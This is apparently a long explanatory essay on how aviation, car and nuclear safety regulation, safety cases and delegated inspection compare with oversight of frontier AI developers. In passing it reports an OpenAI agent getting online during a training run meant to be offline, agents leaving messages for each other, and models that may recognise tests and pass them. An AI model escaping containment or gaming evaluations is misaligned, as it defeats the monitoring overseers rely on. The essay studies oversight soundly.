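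Industry hopes both regulators will accept a single standard, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body, has been working on one since 2019. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date was June 2026, according to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The date has since slipped to the end of the year, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. A manufacturer can't use the standard if its hazard assessment puts the component at level A or B.

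Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern is that the draft will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It would rather have applicants measure how large the network's errors are, how confident anyone can be in that estimate, and how much a small change in the input alters the output, and check whether the data cover every valid input. The FAA's view seems more useful for frontier developers, because DO-178C's process has decades of safe flying behind it, while nobody has comparable evidence that a particular way of training a large model makes it safe. But the limits on testing described in the previous section also apply to the finished network, so measuring it can't replace a sound process.

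### Learning in service

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can approve a fixed network like other equipment. The manufacturer can collect data in flight and train a better version on the ground, but the new version needs its own assurance before installation, which limits how often the network can be updated. A network that changes in flight may get worse after approval, and nobody can check each version. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations, and the draft joint standard excludes it.

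The weights of a frontier model normally stay fixed between releases, so by this definition it is learned AI. But the product around it can change even when the weights don't. For example, an agent that saves notes for later sessions can behave differently next week, and OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for each other for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A developer following the FAA's distinction would have to treat saved notes as part of the system and either test their effects or delete them.

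### Car hazards without a fault

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at her phone. No part had broken, so ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, barely applied.

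ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this kind of hazard. It deals with harm that occurs without any fault, because a design handles some situation badly or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Engineers sort the situations a car may meet into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles them, and tests confirm it | Engineers change the design or keep the car out of them |
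| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of them, but the car would cope | Engineers search for them through analysis, simulation and road driving |

The aim is to make both unsafe groups small enough. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk was an unknown, unsafe scenario until somebody thought of it or a car encountered it. Searching can never show that no such scenarios remain, so engineers have to judge when they have searched enough, partly by how rarely they find new problems. Narrowing the operational design domain often takes less work than further searching, because a company whose cars don't drive in snow doesn't have to discover everything that can go wrong in it.

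Two newer documents build on this. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. Like EASA's guidance, it covers the choice and quality of data, training, testing and monitoring after release, and calls for an argument that ties the evidence together. Unlike the aviation drafts, it doesn't limit how critical the component may be. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the whole vehicle for cars that can drive themselves without constant human supervision, including how they reach a safe stop when something goes wrong. Neither document is a full international standard; ISO uses the labels PAS and TS for work that is urgent or still developing.

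### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its operational design domain consists of streets it has mapped in detail, and it can suspend service in severe weather. It has published more safety data than any rival.

The most detailed study is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

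| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 82% |
| All crashes with a serious injury or death | 85% |

By September 2025, Waymo had counted 127 million miles. It estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

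The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo reports even trivial crashes, but people often don't call the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate, assuming that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, an 80% reduction would shrink, but only to roughly 71%.

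A stronger criticism is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo tried a harder comparison in 2022, when it simulated past fatal crashes in a suburb of Phoenix. Its software avoided 75% of the collisions, while a simulated driver who never looked away avoided 62.5%. That advantage is much smaller than the one over the benchmark, and it comes from Waymo's own simulation.

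Outside checks exist but are incomplete. The journal's reviewers examined the method, and Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, so other researchers can recount them. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because average human drivers would have had only one or two in 127 million miles. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, though Waymo doesn't appear to have caused them. In one of these crashes, in San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles.

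A good average safety record can also hide a particular weakness. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software, but the district reported more cases, and the company issued a recall. Passing a stopped school bus is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 describes, and it barely affected the crash statistics because no child was hit. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent a confirmation request to remote staff. Remote help had worked for occasional problems, but the power cut affected the whole fleet, and so many requests arrived at once that cars sat blocking junctions.

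Still, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on these streets. The reductions are large and appear in most types of crash, and insurance claims support the same conclusion.

### Restricting a general-purpose model

Waymo could collect this evidence because its cars do one job in a limited area. The company can describe that area, drive it repeatedly and usually tell when a car is about to leave it. If the software's confidence is low, ordinary code can slow the car to a stop. People notice injuries, and a mile driven by the car is reasonably comparable to a mile driven by a person.

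A general-purpose model has no such area. Its users may ask about tax law, a rash or a broken database, so nobody can collect test data that represent all their requests, and the unknown, unsafe group has no obvious limit. No simple program can check whether medical advice is sound and replace it with something safe if it isn't. Some failures, such as a subtle security flaw in code the model wrote, also go unnoticed for months.

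One reply is that a developer can restrict the deployment even if the model is general. Suppose a shop uses a frontier model to handle refunds. The agent can see only the signed-in customer's orders, can refund at most $100 an order, and needs a person's approval after 50 refunds a day. Whatever the model does, it can't wrongly pay out more than $5,000 a day without that approval. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so engineers can check it by ordinary methods. If the agent gets stuck, it can pass the customer to a human. The FAA similarly accepts less assurance for a small drone because the harm it can do is limited even if its software fails.

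I think this reply is right for a large share of business uses, and developers could strengthen it by stating a domain for each product and refusing to support use outside it. But this approach mainly limits the agent's actions and does little to limit its inputs. A customer can still paste in any text, including instructions meant to mislead the model, so the shop has to assume that the agent will at some point try every action its permissions allow.

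Restrictions also help less when a model's answer can itself cause harm. A chatbot with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon, and only limits on its users or its answers would help with that. Many of the most valuable uses also need broad permissions, because an agent that does research or maintains a company's software has to read unfamiliar material, run code and often reach the internet. Even when the task is narrow, the limits on the agent have to be enforced. The OpenAI agent that got online on 20 September was supposed to be doing a search task offline.

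Thousands of restricted deployments may also run on the same model. Each shop would see only its own customers, so a flaw that cost a few hundred dollars there might look like a minor bug. The flaw could appear everywhere on the same day, as happened with Waymo's cars in the power cut, and the developer is probably the only party able to add up the losses.

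## Safety cases and the decision to release

Before a shop releases the refund agent described above, someone has to decide whether its limits and tests provide enough protection. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. A safety case for one shop's agent therefore does not cover the same model with different tools.

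### A safety case for the refund agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something people can check, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case also has a context, which states the conditions it applies to, and it should record defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if correct.

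A small case for the refund agent might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day in wrong refunds unless a person approves more |
| Context | One shop, with an agent that can read the signed-in customer's orders and issue refunds |
| Argument | The agent can pay out money only through the refund tool, so limits on that tool also limit the loss |
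| Sub-claim 1 | The payment software rejects any refund above $100. Evidence: testers tried 500 larger refunds, and it rejected them all |
| Sub-claim 2 | The software allows only 50 refunds a day without approval. Evidence: a test agent asked for 60, and the software held back the last ten |
| Sub-claim 3 | The agent has no other way to pay out money. Evidence: an engineer from another team checked its permissions |
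| Defeater | A customer might trick the agent. Answer: the case already assumes that every refund could be wrong |

The case looks sound, but suppose the testers ran a single copy of the agent, while the shop runs eight copies at busy times and each keeps its own count. The agents could then pay out:

8 copies × 50 refunds × $100 = $40,000 a day

The evidence for the second sub-claim is accurate, but it doesn't support what the case needs. The argument needs all three sub-claims, so the top claim is false even though the other two are true. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes the measured claim, here that one copy stopped at 50, from the useful claim, that the shop stops at 50. Many weak safety cases support the measured claim but not the useful one. Asking "What if several copies run at once?" would have revealed the gap in this case.

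Small doubts also add up. If a top claim depends on ten independent sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). In the worst case, where no two sub-claims can be false at the same time, the chance is 50%.

### From British reactors to driverless cars

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They spread to offshore oil after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that regulators had relied too much on detailed rules and inspections. He recommended that each operator show in writing that it had found the major hazards of its own platform and controlled them. Regulations introduced in 1992 barred a platform from operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

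In civil aviation, by contrast, an airliner's manufacturer mostly shows that it has met the rules and followed accepted standards, without writing out one overall argument. That is why Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applied the method to self-driving vehicles. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, and the standard gives long lists of things to consider, including unusual road users, maintenance mistakes and software updates. It doesn't set the number of miles a car must drive or the sensors it must carry. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that could show, after release, that a claim was wrong. For example, if the case claims that the car stops for school buses, the company should count how often it fails to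 stop. Compliance is voluntary in the United States unless a contract or a local rule requires it.

This history suggests that older industries became safe partly through open debate, not only through standards and discipline. The British offshore regime came out of a public inquiry. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, say a public inquiry also led to Britain's published approach to deciding which risks are tolerable. They regard that decision as social and political because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They write that the engineering of critical systems "has evolved through open and diverse discussion".

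### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft XV230 was on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Minutes after it refuelled in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped into a compartment near the wing and touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The crew had no way to put out a fire there.

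The danger came from modifications made years apart, including air-to-air refuelling equipment first fitted in a hurry during the Falklands War in 1982. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had an opportunity to find the danger when they produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

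Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review of the accident and published its findings in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet gave the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The ministry's team then had to settle the open hazards, and it rated the risk of fire from the hot duct as tolerable because it assumed that fuel leaks were improbable, although leaks were common on these ageing aircraft. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly.

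The conclusion about the fire hazard rested on a single rating, and anyone who compared that rating with the maintenance records could have seen that it was wrong. The safety case may even have done harm, because without it the ministry would at least have known that nobody had examined the aircraft systematically.

Haddon-Cave still thought the method was worth keeping. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Some AI researchers have since suggested that developers write both a safety case and a risk case, although the inventors of the risk case meant it as a replacement.

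### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. A hazard analyst has the opposite job of finding ways the system could kill someone. Leveson also complained that papers on safety cases mostly offered opinions or instructions and seldom tested whether the method prevented accidents.

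The Nimrod case fits her criticism well, but one disaster can't show how often safety cases fail in this way. Haddon-Cave also found plain neglect, which could have undermined any method. Teams can fill in a compliance checklist just as thoughtlessly, and with a written argument, critics can at least challenge the reasoning.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards of safety cases, and they designed their own version, Assurance 2.0, to counter both. Authors record every doubt in the case and, before they finish, must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Each doubt stays on file so that later reviewers can see how it was resolved. Someone can also argue in a counter-case that the system is unsafe.

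They also want authors to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer gives even odds that a model is safe, and a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

But if an unsafe model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence only to:

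0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

The result in both test reports would be "passed". An author who wants a positive answer can easily leave out the second probability, which is often the harder one to estimate for a frontier model.

Bloomfield and Rushby are promoting their own method and don't provide a trial showing that it produces better decisions. The remedies also depend on people carrying them out. QinetiQ, for example, was formally independent, but this didn't help because it didn't challenge what it was given.

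### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI set out its approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got online during training. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

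OpenAI had already been using the term. Its safety case for the 20 September training run stated isolation and monitoring as separate assumptions, so the company could see which had failed. This is one advantage of writing a safety case.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover three groups of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, to which the people running the training have to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a prepared plan for pausing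 every affected run.

On paper, this process is stronger than the one behind the Nimrod case. The dissent addresses Leveson's criticism directly, though its author is a colleague of the people whose work it attacks. Everyone with a veto also works for the company, and the head of research presumably wants the run to succeed. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case. OpenAI has described the work of its new outside assessors as "complementing our safety cases", as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

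The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's internal use or its release to customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which agents run. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the group only made recommendations, which the company's leaders could reject.

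Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a safety case is its risk reports. An early one, from October 2025, covered sabotage, the risk that a model such as Claude Opus 4 might act against its developer's wishes and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It had one of its own teams challenge the reasoning and asked METR for an outside review. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument, and Anthropic published the criticism.

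In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, began requiring the company to publish such a report every three to six months. Each report must explain what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, how its safeguards address this and how much risk remains. The policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances. The new version also weakened Anthropic's pledge to stop development when its safeguards fell short. The company no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

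| | British offshore safety case | OpenAI's training safety case | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One platform, from design to dismantling | Reinforcement learning runs and research jobs with agents | Severe risks from the company's models |
| Reviewer | A government regulator | Senior staff, after a written dissent | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some circumstances |
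| If the case fails | The platform may not operate | Any of the senior reviewers can stop the run | No automatic stop; the company decides |

Even without a rule, unfavorable evidence can still lead a developer to stop a release. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests, but nothing outside the company required it to.

### How far these documents meet the older standard

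Bloomfield and Rushby treat the safety case as the last of eight steps in engineering a critical system. Engineers first describe the environment, the system's requirements, its hazards and the safety requirements that follow from them, then check that those safety requirements deal with every hazard. They specify, build and verify the system only after that check. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to verification and trace the failures to earlier steps, as with the 737 MAX and its reliance on one sensor.

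Almost every step is difficult for a frontier model. The early steps are incomplete because developers can't list every environment the model will work in. For verification, they fall back on testing the model from the outside, which includes having experts try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say such testing provides "very low confidence". They add that critical systems need different methods from everyday ones, so doing the usual tests more carefully isn't enough.

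In late 2024, they wrote that the company and national frameworks they had examined also relied on adjusting the model to fix problems, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring containment and monitoring outside the model. A safety case is also easier to make for training than for release, because the developer owns the computers, chooses the tools and sets the tasks. It can describe the training environment in some detail, whereas customers choose much of the environment after release.

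Feakins and colleagues object instead that in most published work on frontier safety cases, the case starts when the model is finished, and the argument for safety is that tests didn't reveal anything dangerous. Engineers in older industries build the case from the start of design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's proposal moves in this direction, but reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, when the developer has already chosen the data that gave the model much of its knowledge.

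They also find safety cases that lack an argument. One published template uses evidence alone to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. It needs to explain why a model that failed the test tasks would also fail against a real target, even with better tools and help from skilled criminals. The refund case has the same gap, but this one is much harder to close.

Documenting every decision from the first day, as they recommend, will help a developer catch more mistakes, but it won't give the developer a way to predict how a trained model behaves in conditions nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues emphasize this difficulty more. Traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against,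 so developers can argue only that the model is no worse than the person or program it replaces, even though that person or program may never have had a safety case.

They also point out that many businesses build on a model that another company can update without notice. The refund case would still hold after an update because its limits apply whatever the model does, but a claim that the agent gives honest answers would need new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction for nuclear reactors. A power station can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, and this is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Developers can sometimes make the stronger kind of argument about what an agent can access, but not yet about what it will try to do.

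In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines as far better than existing practice but worries about the habit of listing risks and answering each one, and doesn't think that following all of the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently capable system. Such a system might find a route that isn't on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby set a standard that would address this, under which authors accept a conclusion only if they can't conceive of new information that would change it, but no developer could honestly say that about a frontier model today.

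### Writing a case at the pace of release

The practical objection is that developers release models too quickly for anyone to write a rigorous case. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled its planned successor. A hazard analysis, independent challenge and repeated tests could easily take longer than that, so the finished case might describe a model that customers no longer used. A critic whom Feakins and colleagues discuss goes further, arguing that safety cases make people reason badly and that developers should put the effort into gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper case is to gather evidence about risk.

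More time alone doesn't solve the problem, since the Nimrod case took about four years. Some of the work can carry over from one model to the next. A developer's sandbox, monitoring and shutdown systems may change less than the model, so engineers could keep those parts of the argument and replace only the evidence that a new model makes outdated. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates, and claims that update as new measurements come in. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in an American military research programme that automatically fed the results of analysis tools into safety cases. They found that greater automation was feasible, although some of the tools were immature.

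However, reuse makes it easier to repeat the Nimrod mistake. A team that changes the model's name in last month's document will probably keep last month's assumptions too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that language models could help put claims into a consistent logical form, but if a developer lets the model being assessed write the whole argument, the argument may have the same blind spots as the model.

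Bloomfield and Rushby advise matching the rigour of a safety case to the decision, by asking how much harm could happen before anyone noticed a mistake and whether it could then be undone. A shop can switch off an AI refund agent the same afternoon, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so lack of time is a poor excuse for a less rigorous case for publishing weights.

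Developers can also partly choose their pace. Under the British offshore rules, an operator has to wait until its safety case is ready. OpenAI says its new requirements already slow its releases, as one would expect if they sometimes change a decision. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for common standards in their November 2026 proposal. At the first capability limit they proposed, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. But InfoCom reports that the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

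## Independent approval and delegated inspectors

OpenAI's own staff decide whether a training run goes ahead, but an aircraft maker needs government approval before it can sell a new design. Car makers also need approval in Europe, but in the United States they certify their own cars and the regulator acts if something goes wrong.

### Before and after the sale

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It does the work, the FAA reviews part of it, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. An all-new design usually takes five to nine years. The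 factory needs a separate production certificate, and each aircraft it builds needs an airworthiness certificate. Once the type is in service, the manufacturer must report certain failures, and the FAA can order airlines to make repairs or stop flying it.

A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply to amend the existing certificate, and the parts it doesn't change can mostly stay under the older rules. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, which shares a certificate with the original 737 of 1967.

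In the European Union, a car maker applies to the approval authority of any one member state. The car maker pays a laboratory designated by that authority to test sample vehicles. If they pass, the maker can sell identical cars throughout the EU. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, a new law required national authorities to test cars already on the market. It also let the European Commission fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

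American car makers don't need federal safety approval. Under the 1966 safety law, the manufacturer labels each car to certify that it meets federal standards. NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

| | American aircraft | European cars | American cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The FAA approves the design, the factory and each aircraft | A national authority approves the type | The manufacturer certifies its own cars |
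| Who tests | The manufacturer, with the FAA or its delegates checking | A laboratory that the manufacturer pays | The manufacturer |
| After sale | The manufacturer reports failures, and the FAA can order repairs | Authorities test cars in use and can withdraw approval | NHTSA tests cars, investigates defects and orders recalls |

Self-certification works best when a standard describes a test that anyone can repeat, such as a crash test with a limit on how far the dummy's chest may compress. The United States has no such federal standard for how well software drives. Waymo didn't need NHTSA's approval for its driving software, though it did need permits from California. A developer releasing a frontier model in the United States is in a similar position, since it vouches for its own product without a federal standard to test it against.

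### Inspectors on the company payroll

The law allows delegated approval, in which a company's own staff carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. One reason is that the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check an entire airliner. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that working without delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Another reason is that company engineers often understand a new technology better than the regulator does.

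Suppose a Boeing engineer designs a bracket and calculates how much load it can bear. A second Boeing engineer, whom the company has authorised to act for the FAA, checks the calculation against the rules and signs a form approving it. The FAA may never look at the bracket. The second engineer has to think like a regulator but also works for a manager who wants the aircraft finished.

The FAA used to appoint many of these people individually and deal with them directly. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005 and Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them, while the FAA supervised the company's organisation as a whole. By the time of the MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

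### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of the Airbus A320. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Airworthiness rules require the controls to become harder to pull as an aircraft gets closer to a stall. Boeing met this requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

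At first MCAS worked only at high speed. It acted when two different kinds of sensor showed a problem, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then revealed similar handling trouble at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing approved a version that could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. On any flight, this version read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which are vanes on the nose that measure the direction of the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later.

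Boeing's analysts rated an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. If they had rated it catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have barred a design that depended on one vane. In giving the lower ratings, they assumed that pilots would start to counter the movement within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. The analysts also considered the fault in isolation, although a broken vane would set off a stall warning and false speed alerts at the same time.

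Some FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers did not. On the day Boeing approved the stronger version, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA's training specialists to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed because they believed MCAS would operate only in rare conditions at high speed. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training light, since it had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

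On 29 October 2018, a vane on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

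### What the investigators found

The FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to help review the certification. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread information about MCAS across many documents, and the FAA's staff never had a full picture of how the software had changed. The reviewers thought the staff would probably have examined it much more closely if they had known. They also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, and too few specialists in the FAA office that oversaw them.

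In a harsher report in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee found that several delegates had known about the ten-second simulator result but none had told the FAA. One delegate had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane, but Boeing kept the design.

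However, more government inspectors might not have been enough, because even inspectors who are independent of the company need superiors who are willing to delay the company. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a burst engine, the kind of debris that destroyed Flight 232's hydraulics, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and about important changes to it. The FAA approves each delegate instead of leaving the choice to the company, and the law forbids managers to interfere with delegates' work. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it can delegate approval of certain critical features.

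The FAA still delegates because the staffing problem persists. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had made it harder, but not impossible, for managers to retaliate against delegates. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

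### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access". These evaluators can publish criticism but can't block anything, whereas Boeing's delegates are employees who can withhold a legally required approval.

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They were worried about trade secrets, which can include facts an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

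By 15 October, Anthropic had given six people from the nonprofit METR company laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. METR had much less information when it reviewed part of a risk report earlier in the year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied on material including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to about two dozen questions.

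METR is the only evaluator with this access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, evaluators do narrow studies and need permission to publish. Under these terms, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and their terms are tighter:

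- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. They can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, according to terms that thezvi quotes.
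- Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves its staff and can decline its requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group says that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. It will, however, publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
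- METR plans to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and chooses its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. That is useful work, but it resembles consulting more than inspection.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding would be unfavourable. An outsider would find it hard to tell which of these reasons was the real one. The assessors' right to say publicly what they couldn't see is therefore probably the most valuable term in these agreements. The FAA's certification engineers had no comparable list of what Boeing hadn't shown them.

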